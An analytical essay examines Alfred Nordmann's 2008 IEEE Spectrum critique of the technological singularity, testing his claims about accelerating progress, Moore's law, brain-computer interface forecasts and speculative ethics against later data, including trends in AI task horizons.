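# Alfred Nordmann's "Singular Simplicity": a 2008 critique of the technological singularity

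## The singularity idea, the magazine issue and the essay

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines, or enhanced human minds, exceed human intelligence, and after which change becomes too fast or too strange for anyone to foresee. People who expect it, usually within decades, are called singularitarians. In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a special report on the idea. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann contributed a four-page essay, *Singular Simplicity*, which was among the harshest pieces in the issue. Nordmann (2008) accused singularitarians of "sloppy reasoning, wishful thinking, and irresponsibility".

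Whether the accusation is justified depends a good deal on which singularity Nordmann meant, because by 2008 the word had too many meanings to be clear.

### Several ideas under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. They range from an explosion of machine intelligence to the moment when growth starts to slow down. He thought most of them fell into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. A slightly different division works better for reading Nordmann: self-improving intelligence, accelerating growth, and the promise of endless life. The last is not on Sandberg's list, but it annoyed the magazine's editors most.

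The argument from self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Writing in 1965, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century. The argument assumes that someone builds the machine and that each round of improvement makes the next one easy enough for the process to continue. It does not depend on Good's date, which was wrong, or on a chart of past progress.

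Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Any of these would be enough for a singularity, because he considered superhuman intelligence its essential feature. He argued that such intelligence would make progress much faster, and that people could no more foresee the result than animals could have foreseen human history.

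Vinge also predicted a date. Computer hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve", so he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The 1993 paper also describes how the prediction might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the singularity would never happen. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought it the most likely non-catastrophic future. In his article for IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), he kept the 2030 date, barring disasters.

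Accelerating growth is an older theme. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the "ever-accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge quotes the passage and notes that von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. By 2008 the chief spokesman for this version was the inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near*. In Sandberg's account of Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", each stage of evolution, biological or technological, supplies the methods that create the next, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself rises. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it and growth resumes.

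Computing is Kurzweil's favourite example. He told eWeek that the growth of the microchip was "not the first but the fifth paradigm" of exponential growth in computing, after the punch-card calculators of the 1890 census, relay machines, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors. Pointing out that chips will hit a physical limit does not by itself refute him, because he expects each method to hit one. He does, however, need to give a reason to think that a successor will always appear.

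A little mathematics shows how far apart accelerating growth and the intelligence explosion are. Sandberg discusses a simple model in which knowledge X grows according to

X′(t) = gX(t)^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. The curve gets very steep, but it is finite at every date and has no special point on it anywhere: people in 1900 and people in 2000 would each look back on a flat past and forward to a cliff. If φ is greater than 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible. He treats such a date as a sign that the model is about to stop applying and that some abrupt change of regime may be near. So an exponential trend, even one that continues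 for a very long time, does not deliver a singularity by itself. Something has to happen on the way up, and in most tellings that something is the arrival of machines cleverer than their makers.

Another part of the singularity idea is endless life, usually through uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it continues there. In Scientific American's *One Singular Sensation* (2008), a podcast interview about the issue, Spectrum's executive editor Glenn Zorpette described two variants: the copied mind might live in a sophisticated robot body, or in "some elaborate virtual paradise". The science journalist John Horgan added that immortality was a big part of Kurzweil's vision in particular, and that in some of his writings it might come through genetic engineering or drugs, without artificial intelligence. Uploading assumes that a mind is a pattern which can leave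 its brain and still be the same person. Good's argument does not need this assumption, because machines could outthink everyone alive even if no human mind had been uploaded.

### Moore's Law

All of this relied on the trend now called Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who co-founded Fairchild Semiconductor and later Intel, noticed how quickly the number of transistors on a chip was rising. According to *Moore's Law*, a short history from ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, he predicted that the number would double every year for the next decade, and in 1975 changed this to every two years. Other sources, including *FAB Expectations*, an October 2008 article in the magazine of the optics society SPIE, give the 1975 figure as 18 months. Nordmann writes "18 to 24 months", which covers both. Over twenty years, doubling every 24 months multiplies the count by about a thousand, while doubling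 every 18 months multiplies it by about ten thousand.

The doubling comes mostly from shrinking transistors. Manufacturers print circuits onto silicon with light, and in 2008 the smallest feature they could print was shrinking to about 70 percent of its width every two years. A transistor with 70 percent of the length and width takes up 49 percent of the area, so roughly twice as many fit in the same space.

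The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how the article behind Moore's Law recorded the beginnings of a trend and gave chipmakers a goal, which they pursued for fifty years. To some degree, then, the prediction held because companies spent money to make it hold. People use Moore's Law loosely as a measure of computing power, but it only describes transistor counts and doesn't cover software, let alone intelligence. Vinge used the hardware trend to put a date on the singularity, and Kurzweil used it as one instance of a much broader law.

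### The June 2008 issue

Zorpette told Scientific American that the special report began when Harry Goldstein, the journalist who ran Spectrum's website, noticed that 2008 would be fifteen years after Vinge's paper. The editors called the issue "The Rapture of the Geeks". The interviewer suggested that the issue's whole point was to call the singularity garbage. Horgan, who had written the lead article, referred the question to Zorpette, his editor, who replied that the magazine had "a lot of problems with a number of the scenarios".

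In *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to the IEEE Spectrum issue, Zorpette asks why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answers, "Because we all know it's wrong." He complains of "gaping, take-my-word-for-it extrapolations" and a poor grasp of neuroscience. He also notes that the forecast dates are early enough to save the forecasters themselves from death. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of the dates, but most of the rest is ridicule, and he leaves the arguments to his contributors.

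Zorpette concedes a lot. He calls the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer", thinks someone will eventually build a conscious machine, and expects computers to become "really and truly ridiculously powerful". He disputes the timetable and, above all, the idea of immortality. He mentions that some versions of the singularity leave out "the life-everlasting stuff", but nearly all his criticism is of the version that includes it.

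The editors say they invited half a dozen people for their achievements and writings and, with a few exceptions, chose people who had not publicly embraced or rejected the singularity. Even if the selection was neutral, the introduction was not, since it presents Nordmann as one of three contributors who explain where singularitarian visions are "myopic". Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008) carried the press announcement on 16 May. Most of the pieces below are named in that announcement, and the others come from the issue itself.

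- Susan Hassler's *Un-assuming the singularity* (2008): a one-page editorial on how far off the singularity is.
- Glenn Zorpette, "Waiting for the Rapture": the introduction.
- Paul Wallich, "Who's Who": a scorecard of believers, atheists and agnostics.
- John Horgan, "The Consciousness Conundrum": how little neuroscientists know about the way a brain makes a mind.
- Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, "Can Machines Be Conscious?": yes, eventually, and a test for it.
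- Sally Adee, "Reverse Engineering the Brain": a project to map the brain in fine detail.
- Robin Hanson, "Economics of the Singularity": what cheap machines of human ability would do to work and growth.
- Richard Jones, "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture": the physical obstacles to tiny medical robots.
- Alfred Nordmann, "Singular Simplicity".
- Rodney Brooks, "I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot": a gradual merging of people and machines.
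- Tekla Perry on Kurzweil and the physicist Neil Gershenfeld: two opposite-looking views of computers and reality.
- "Tech Luminaries Address the Singularity": short opinions from well-known technologists, Gordon Moore among them.
- Vernor Vinge, "Signs of the Singularity": a reply to the sceptics, and symptoms to watch for.

In his introduction, Zorpette lists the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold with Nordmann and Jones as the third critic of singularitarian myopia, but Arnold appears in neither the press announcement nor the abridged edition of the issue that the writer Andy Ross put online. It is unclear what he contributed, which is a pity, since a chip specialist's view of Moore's Law would have gone well with Nordmann's.

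The two camps kept talking to each other. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists Zorpette and Horgan as speakers at that year's gathering of singularitarians, alongside Kurzweil and Vinge.

### Nordmann's essay

Nordmann was a professor of philosophy and the history of science at the technical university in Darmstadt, Germany. According to the magazine's note on him, he was interested in Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy, in Heinrich Hertz, who was both a physicist and a philosopher of science, and in how new disciplines such as nanotechnology begin. This was useful background for the essay, because nanotechnology in 2008 came with large promises. Nordmann remarks drily that the bio- and nanotechnologies surrounding him "so far haven't affected my life at all".

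Nordmann first denies that technological progress has accelerated, because his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw more important changes than he has. Even if innovation had sped up, he continues, predicting the singularity would be mere extrapolation of a measured trend beyond the data. Singularitarians extend Moore's Law past the physical limits that chipmakers themselves expect, and then apply its curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and the cognitive sciences. His two examples are the brain–computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity into commands or text, and the "lab on a chip", which runs many chemical tests on a drop of blood. In both cases, he argues, excitement about what is supposedly coming diverts public debate from the problems of technologies already in use. Nordmann thinks so many people believe the story because research now crosses so many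 disciplines that experts must take one another's claims on trust, and have little incentive to challenge the outrageous ones.

These steps apply to some versions of the singularity more than others. The denial of acceleration is aimed at claims like Kurzweil's. It also counts against Vinge's 1993 paper, which opens by calling accelerating progress the central feature of the century, but it doesn't affect Good's argument. The attack on extrapolation, if it succeeds, undermines Kurzweil's curve and Vinge's date, but not the reasoning about machines that design better machines. The complaint about diverted debate applies to any version that people treat as imminent. The point about trust explains how a belief spreads, but true beliefs can spread that way too.

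Nordmann mentions uploading in a sarcastic sentence in his first paragraph but never rebuts it directly. He comes closest when he says that a real "mind-machine interface" would require knowing far more about how specific thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain. This gap in knowledge is at least as much of a problem for anyone who hopes to copy a whole mind.

Nordmann mentions self-improvement only near the start, where he notes that singularitarians expect machines to "become conscious and then perfect themselves" and refers readers to the rest of the issue. A reader who signed as TomC complained about this in a September 2009 comment on the online version. He wrote that a history of accelerating technology is "only supporting evidence, not a necessary condition", and that the real question is whether anyone can get enough processing power to produce an AI that improves itself.

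## Whether progress had accelerated, and what a trend can show

### Two lifetimes

Nordmann tests whether progress is accelerating by comparing his life with his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, most vaccines, nuclear power, plastics and the computer. Nordmann, born in 1956, can add the information age, the birth-control pill and a moon landing "with little to come of it". To show that the inventions of her lifetime mattered more to people, he cites one statistic, an 80 percent fall in child mortality in industrialised countries over that period.

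Nordmann's comparison with his grandmother is a little unfair, because she lived about eighty years and he was fifty-two when he wrote. He also counts semiconductors and computers among the advances of her lifetime, though most of their effects came after her death.

Several readers complained in the online comments that Nordmann had picked inventions to suit his conclusion. TomC, the reader who had wanted some discussion of self-improvement, wrote that he started out agreeing with Nordmann but changed his mind while listing what had altered people's lives since about 1957. His list included container shipping, satellite navigation and magnetic resonance imaging. A longer list doesn't settle much, because nobody has a way to compare the importance of a brain scanner with that of a light bulb. Another reader, Gunome, made the better point that nobody can yet tell which recent inventions will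 turn out to be important, and asked when people had definitively recognised the car as revolutionary. Nordmann does not mention the iPhone, which was a year old when the essay appeared.

The mortality figure seems to be stronger evidence, although children's deaths kept falling in later decades. A reader who signed as JS objected that sewers and clean water had saved most of those children, and that antibiotics came after most of the decline. That is a fair criticism of the list, but it hardly weakens the grandmother's case, because sewers are technology too. In official US statistics, about 100 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday in 1915 and about 25 in 1965, a fall of 75 percent. Between 1956, when Nordmann was born, and 2008, the figure fell from 26 to 6.6, also 75 percent. The earlier fall was about four times as large in deaths per 1,000 babies and equal in proportion,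 so neither measure shows an acceleration. People who think in exponentials compare proportions, while Nordmann compares what the change meant to families.

His claim that illness and death from cancer and stroke continue "practically unabated" is weaker. He was wrong about stroke, since age-adjusted figures from the US National Center for Health Statistics show deaths falling from about 180 per 100,000 people in 1950 to roughly 40 in 2008. His description fits cancer better. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate rose until 1991, then fell by nearly a fifth by 2008, in good part because people smoked less. By 2022 it was about a third below its 1991 level. The number of cancer deaths kept growing because the population grew and aged, and this may be what Nordmann had in mind.

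The Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?*, one reply from the singularity's sympathisers, concedes that middle-class families in the 1950s lived about as comfortably as their grandchildren. It attributes this to opponents who obstructed the use of new knowledge, especially in consumer products and in fields that lend themselves to scare stories, such as nuclear power. On this account, science itself kept advancing, as did computing, which had few opponents. This left an "overhang" of unused knowledge that a change of culture, or a bolder country such as China, could release almost overnight.

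One of the reply's examples of recent science, a workable quantum electrodynamics, dates from the late 1940s, and another, the mapping of the human brain, had not yet been done in any detail. Opposition certainly slowed nuclear power, but the reply's main example of blocked technology is "real nanotechnology", the atom-by-atom manufacturing that Eric Drexler, a founder of the institute, had promised. Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, recounts the chemist Richard Smalley's objection that chemical bonds are too sticky for a tiny mechanical hand to pick up atoms and release them precisely. If Smalley was right, chemistry rather than protest prevented this kind of manufacturing.

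### The productivity chart

Nordmann thinks intelligent people believe technological progress is accelerating because of a chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity, which rises slowly until about 1750 and then almost vertically. He attributes the change to the spread of capitalism, an economic system "predicated on economic growth". New markets and a finer division of labour raise output, he says, but they are not technological progress.

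Nordmann gives technology too little credit for economic growth. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow calculated that about an eighth of the doubling in US output per hour between 1909 and 1949 came from workers having more capital to work with. He called the rest "technical change", a category that included better organisation as well as better machines. Capitalism may have paid for the new techniques, but without them growth in output per hour would have levelled off.

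A stronger objection to the chart would have been that any exponential curve shows such a cliff, even though its growth rate is constant. Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, and that rate has not risen. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis went further and said that US output was no longer growing exponentially.

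Kurzweil replied, in a response printed with that chapter, that output has nothing to do with his thesis. His law covers information technologies, and his measure for computing is calculations per second per constant dollar, which he said had improved for over a century at an increasing rate. Neither the productivity chart nor Nordmann's example of his grandmother counts against this claim, since neither is about the price of calculation. But cheap calculation does not by itself lengthen anyone's life, so Kurzweil needs a further argument to connect the two.

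Modis agreed with Nordmann that change would slow down, but he thought that the baby boomers, who include Nordmann, would turn out to have seen more of it than anyone before or after. Both men reject the singularity, yet they disagree about whether Nordmann or his grandmother lived through more change, which suggests that the comparison is weak evidence of whether progress has accelerated.

Economists and sociologists have since looked for better measures. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) makes an argument close to the grandmother argument and supports it with data. He found that the part of US productivity growth not explained by more capital or better-educated workers was about three times as high from 1920 to 1970 as from 1970 to 2014. Gordon also argues, as Nordmann does not, that electricity, sanitation and the internal combustion engine could be introduced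 only once.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), divided the growth of output by the number of researchers behind it. For the US economy as a whole, this measure of research productivity halved about every thirteen years, but growth held up because the number of researchers kept rising. In the simple model of knowledge growth described earlier, this corresponds to φ below 1, meaning that each discovery makes the next proportional gain harder and keeping the percentage rate steady takes increasing effort.

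A third line of work uses citations. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) measured how disruptive 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents were. A work counts as disruptive if later works cite it but not its sources, because it has in a sense replaced them. Average disruptiveness fell steeply in every broad field after 1945, though the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same. Holst and colleagues (2024) replied that much of the fall came from faulty data. Records with no references automatically receive the maximum disruptiveness score and are more common among old papers, so the citation evidence is the weakest of the three.

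Together, Gordon's and Bloom's findings make Nordmann's denial of acceleration look defensible for the decades he was describing. Their data stop before AI systems began to do research, so they can't be used to judge the 2020s.

### Why Moore's Law held

Nordmann next argues that even if progress had accelerated, a trend continues only as long as its causes do. He takes Moore's Law as his example. Like Brooks, he thinks the law predicted the development of semiconductors so well partly because it "molded that development", since chipmakers spent money to keep to it.

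The history of Moore's law supports Nordmann. According to Mollick (2006), Moore's original graph had five points, and the reasoning behind it was economic. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip, so at any time there is a number of components that minimizes the cost of each one. Moore plotted how that number had grown and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. When he revised the law in 1975, he argued from engineering instead. He expected a new kind of memory chip to use up the gains from clever design within five years, after which doubling would slow to every two years. The new memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and doubling slowed to the rate Moore had predicted almost at once, though not for the reason he gave.

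People also changed what they counted. By the early 1980s they were applying Moore's Law to memory chips, which pack transistors more densely than processors do. Mollick concludes that the law is a series of different laws, each replacing the last when the industry changed.

This matters for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society rather than being steered by it. Mody, borrowing from the sociologist Wiebe Bijker, treats these as two separate claims that people often conflate. Nordmann never uses the term "technological determinism". But if chips improved on schedule because companies agreed on a schedule and paid to meet it, then Moore's law, the best-known curve in technology, is poor evidence that technology develops by its own logic.

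A reader called E. Koreman thought this could not be the whole explanation, because business plans fluctuate with the economy, while Moore's Law had held fairly steady for decades. According to Mollick's history, people revised the law whenever it stopped fitting, which explains part of that steadiness. Competition explains some of the rest. A chipmaker that skipped a generation would have lost its customers to one that didn't, so the industry as a whole chose the pace, but each company had little choice. People outside the industry did have the pace imposed on them. The Japan Times' *Don't underestimate the power of Moore's Law* (2015), a commentary for the fiftieth anniversary, calls the law "a quiet rebuke to those who think we control our destiny", which is a defensible description of how consumers and displaced workers experienced the microchip.

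The argument also works partly against Nordmann, because if belief in a trend helped to keep it going, belief in the singularity might do the same. Mody observes that advocates of a new technology recruit people and institutions by talking as if its arrival were inevitable, which makes it more likely. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar thought from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences. Even if a trend depends on people to sustain it, it does not follow that they will soon stop.

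Physical limits mean that spending cannot keep chip density doubling for ever. Bloom and colleagues calculated that a doubling took more than eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, and in 2015 Intel's chief executive said that a doubling now took about two and a half years. Modis makes the more general claim that every natural growth process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. The early part of the curve shows almost no sign of this. On the standard S-curve, the logistic, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10 percent below the exponential it followed at first.

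Kurzweil replied that his book makes the same point about S-curves, which is why his law relies on a succession of methods. Modis thinks the succession must level off too. Kurzweil accepts an ultimate limit, but puts it at trillions of times the computing power of his day. They disagree about how high the limit is, and curve-fitting cannot settle that. For example, Modis said in 2012 that the number of internet users had stopped growing for the time being, but it has since more than doubled.

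### The brain–computer interface forecast

Nordmann's main example of bad extrapolation is the brain–computer interface. He reports that people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute by 2006. If that rate of progress continues, "the argument goes", the link will be as fast as speech by 2020. He doesn't name anyone who made this forecast, but he quotes a 2002 US government report that expected such methods to sometimes replace speech when speed mattered.

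He also does not show how the numbers lead to 2020. The following arithmetic is not in the essay. Forty bits for a five-letter word is 8 bits a letter, and speech at 150 such words a minute comes to 6,000 bits a minute.

| Assumption | Bits a minute in 2020 | Reaches 6,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the 2002 and 2006 figures | 173 | about 2633 |
| Twentyfold every four years, as from 2002 to 2006 | 1.4 million | 2012–2013 |
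| Doubling every 23 months from 2006 | 6,000 | 2020 |

Only the last row produces the forecast, and its 23 months is the pace of Moore's Law. This fits Nordmann's complaint that singularitarians borrow the chip industry's curve for fields where nobody has measured it, but not his phrase "this rate of progress", because progress at the measured rate would have reached speech years earlier. Because there are only two data points, the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

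Researchers changed methods several times. Until 2020, people with implants typed by steering a cursor or clicking on an on-screen keyboard. The record, set by Pandarinath and colleagues in 2017, was 39 characters a minute. In 2021 Willett and colleagues had a paralysed man imagine writing by hand, and decoded the letters. Then researchers turned to the brain areas that move the mouth and face. Stanford Medicine (2023) described Pat Bennett, who had lost her speech to the nerve disease ALS and whose implant converted her attempts to talk into text. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that result alongside a faster one from the same year with a much smaller vocabulary.

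By 2026 the technology was in use outside the laboratory. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech* describes a man with ALS who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) names him as Casey Harrell. He judged 92 percent of his sentences to be at least mostly correct.

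| Year | Method | Speed a minute | At 8 bits a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Cursor typing | 39 characters | about 310 bits |
| 2021 | Imagined handwriting | 90 characters | 720 bits |
| 2023 | Attempted speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 words | about 2,500 bits |
| 2023 | Attempted speech, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 words | about 3,100 bits |
| 2026 | Attempted speech at home, average | 56 words | about 2,200 bits |

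The forecast for 2020 was therefore wrong by a factor of about twenty. In 2023 the best system reached half the speed of conversation. Speed had doubled about every 32 months since 2006, which is slower than Moore's Law but far faster than a reader of the essay would have guessed. Since 2023 the gains have been in accuracy and everyday use. Other approaches remain slower. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* reports a top speed of 22 words a minute for people who type by attempting finger movements.

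The 8 bits are only a convention for storing a letter, and engineers who measure information more strictly get smaller numbers. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, a participant steered a cursor at 2.90 bits a second, or 174 a minute. This almost equals the straight-line forecast for 2020 by coincidence, but it shows how much the judgment about whether progress accelerated depends on the unit.

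Nordmann thought that extrapolation ignored the "critical limit", the great concentration a person needs to send each bit. Removing that limit would take much more knowledge of how specific thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. The engineers managed without that knowledge by using recordings of brain activity and a statistical model of English. As Freethink's *Paralyzed woman able to speak again, thanks to brain-avatar interface* explains, Bennett spent about 100 hours attempting to repeat sentences while software learned what her brain activity looked like for each of the 39 basic sounds of English. When she tries to speak, the software guesses the sounds and a language model works out the most likely words.

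So Nordmann was wrong about what stood in the way of speed, but right that a "mind-machine interface" is something different from these implants, which decode attempts to move muscles. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review, notes early steps beyond this in two studies that found signals for silent, internal speech in another part of the brain, but those signals are still for speech. A device that decodes attempted talking can help someone who has lost their voice, but it offers no obvious way to communicate faster than talking.

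### What a trend is good for

Vinge replied to Nordmann in the same issue. He conceded that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasting is asking for embarrassment, but wrote that some trends at least raise the possibility of a singularity. He named two, the tendency of life towards greater complexity and the exponential improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that hardware improvement would continue if people kept wanting better hardware and programmers found uses for it.

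This is a sensible position, and an estimate in the same issue provided a test of it. Horgan estimated that the brain performs about 10 quadrillion operations a second, and said that supercomputers would pass that figure within a decade if trends continued. Japan's K computer did so in 2011, but nothing resembling a human mind appeared in it. Extrapolating the trend had correctly predicted computing speed, but it did not show whether that speed was enough to produce a mind. Vinge made a similar point in his response to Modis, where he called the level of computation and software that superhuman intelligence requires "the critical question".

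Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. In his *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, hardware progress stalls, people own enormous databases without the software to exploit them, and in 2040 elderly nerds wander around their retirement homes asking where the singularity is. This caution fits poorly with his standing by 2030 as the date, which he had originally derived from a trend, in the same article where he warned against forecasting from trends.

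People now argue over the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

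This is real acceleration, in a field Nordmann barely discussed. In early 2025 METR had estimated the doubling time at about seven months, from six years of data. The trend is also a much better basis for extrapolation than two measurements of a brain implant, but the date it gives depends heavily on the rate. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months gives a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028. At the older rate of seven months, the horizon reaches that length in the middle of 2030.

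The measure has limits that more data would not remove. Most of the tasks involve software, and the hardest ones have answers that can be checked, unlike much of what people do in a year at work. A system that completes a task half the time is also not reliable enough to be trusted with it. The trend has the kind of causes Nordmann pointed to in the chip industry, since companies pay for ever more computing and research, and AI now does part of the research. Vinge's modest use of trends suits this one. The trend makes year-long tasks a possibility to plan for within a few years, but it doesn't show how long the spending will last.

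## Trust among experts and the cost of debating distant futures

### Trust between disciplines

Nordmann thinks the case for the singularity is so poor that its popularity needs explaining. He attributes it partly to simplicity and technological optimism, which are old, but he thinks experts' need to trust colleagues in other fields is new. A chip with billions of transistors, or a process inside a living cell, is too complicated for one discipline, so specialists from several have to study it together. An electronics engineer and a physiologist cannot check each other's claims about the sensor and the blood. Either would attack an extraordinary claim in their own field, but in a joint project they have reasons to keep quiet, because the money depends on the combined vision and each wants the other's part to work. As a result, Nordmann writes, "modest researchers recruit one another into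 immodest funding schemes".

This explanation is plausible, and Nordmann had first-hand experience of research policy, having coordinated a European report on converging technologies. But he offers almost no evidence for it, naming no oversold project and no researcher who held back a doubt. It also fits nanotechnology programmes better than the leading singularitarians, since Vinge and Kurzweil did not need a partner's grant to publish their forecasts. At most, it explains why other researchers tolerated them.

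If Nordmann is right, promises in multidisciplinary proposals should fail more often than equally ambitious promises from a single discipline, and specialists should be more doubtful of forecasts closer to their own subject. A test of the first prediction would have to compare projects of similar size, because expensive projects may attract big promises whoever takes part.

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that building a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project, which joined neuroscience to computing and medicine, for funding planned at about a billion euros. Up to this point, the case fits Nordmann's account. In 2014, however, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking the project's direction and management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. It ended in 2023 without a simulated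 human brain. The critics came from the field whose claims were at stake, as Nordmann would expect. But they organised only after the EU had awarded the money, and partly because the project's leaders had dropped cognitive neuroscience from the plan.

Nordmann also wanted institutions to check such claims. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog, lists Nordmann's proposals, including a committee of historians and statisticians to assess Kurzweil's thesis and an academy report on whether atom-by-atom manufacturing is possible. The US National Research Council did examine such manufacturing in 2006, at the government's request, and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what it would achieve.

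Ethicists depend on trust as well. Nordmann (2010), in *Philosophy of Technoscience in the Regime of Vigilance*, describes a "division of moral labor" in nanotechnology, in which each side often knows little about the other's problems and methods. An ethicist who takes an engineer's forecast on trust and writes about the dangers of the predicted technology makes the forecast look better supported than it is.

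### "If and then"

Nordmann makes the moral complaint in only a few lines of the 2008 essay. He had already made it at length in *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), a paper about the ethics of nanotechnology. There he criticizes sentences that begin with "if this became possible" and end with a consequence that needs attention now, thereby turning a possibility into an expectation.

Life extension is Nordmann's clearest example. He considers it legitimate to argue that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality was a form of murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality reasonably soon is already complicit in murder. That would create a duty to support research that nobody has shown can succeed. Nordmann quotes the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing death through medicine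 and preventing it by defeating ageing. But Nordmann himself extended that view into an accusation of complicity, so the example illustrates the error but is weaker evidence that anyone committed it.

He calls this kind of debate speculative ethics and makes three charges against it. One is that it passes off remote possibilities, or philosophers' thought experiments, as foresight. He contrasts it with the debate on global warming, in which people first asked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He remarks that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. That was a fair description in 2007, but people can test a forecast and prepare for it at the same time. In 2023, for example, Australia signed a treaty that lets citizens of Tuvalu, a country threatened by rising seas, settle in Australia.

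Nordmann also argues that moral attention is scarce and "must not be squandered on incredible futures". Later writers took up this argument more than his others.

Nordmann's remaining charge, that the debate is unintelligible, is the most philosophical and the least convincing. He argues that people cannot imagine themselves as something other than they are, so nobody can say that humanity would be better off with more Gandhis. In his view, advocates of human enhancement therefore treat a person as a set of functions and ask for more of each, such as greater intelligence or a longer life. This describes much writing on enhancement well, but people can judge that a better memory would be useful without picturing a perfected species. The charge also doesn't apply to intelligent machines, because people can ask what a machine might do without imagining what it would be like to be one.

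*If and Then* contains a short discussion of machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence makes a big assumption that could well turn out false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as a jump from "we cannot be certain" to "the chances are equal", and compared it to creationists demanding absolute proof from biologists. But Bostrom was only asking people to consider a possibility, which looks like good advice given the progress of AI since then.

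### What else the attention could have bought

In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, who studied science policy, turned the point about scarcity into an argument about opportunity cost. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto had warned that ethics was lagging behind nanotechnology. By 2009 the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought too much of this work concerned devices that could read people's thoughts. They described a market in which the most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical study, because it made their predictions more credible.

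The editors of one book on nanoethics had defended work on remote scenarios because the scenarios were disruptive enough to merit consideration. They suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this overlooks the other questions ethicists could have studied in the same time. Ethicists worried about the privacy of thoughts but mostly neglected deep-brain stimulation, which was already helping people with Parkinson's disease and could also alter moods and even personalities. They also paid little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals, and worried instead about diagnosing diseases that doctors could not treat.

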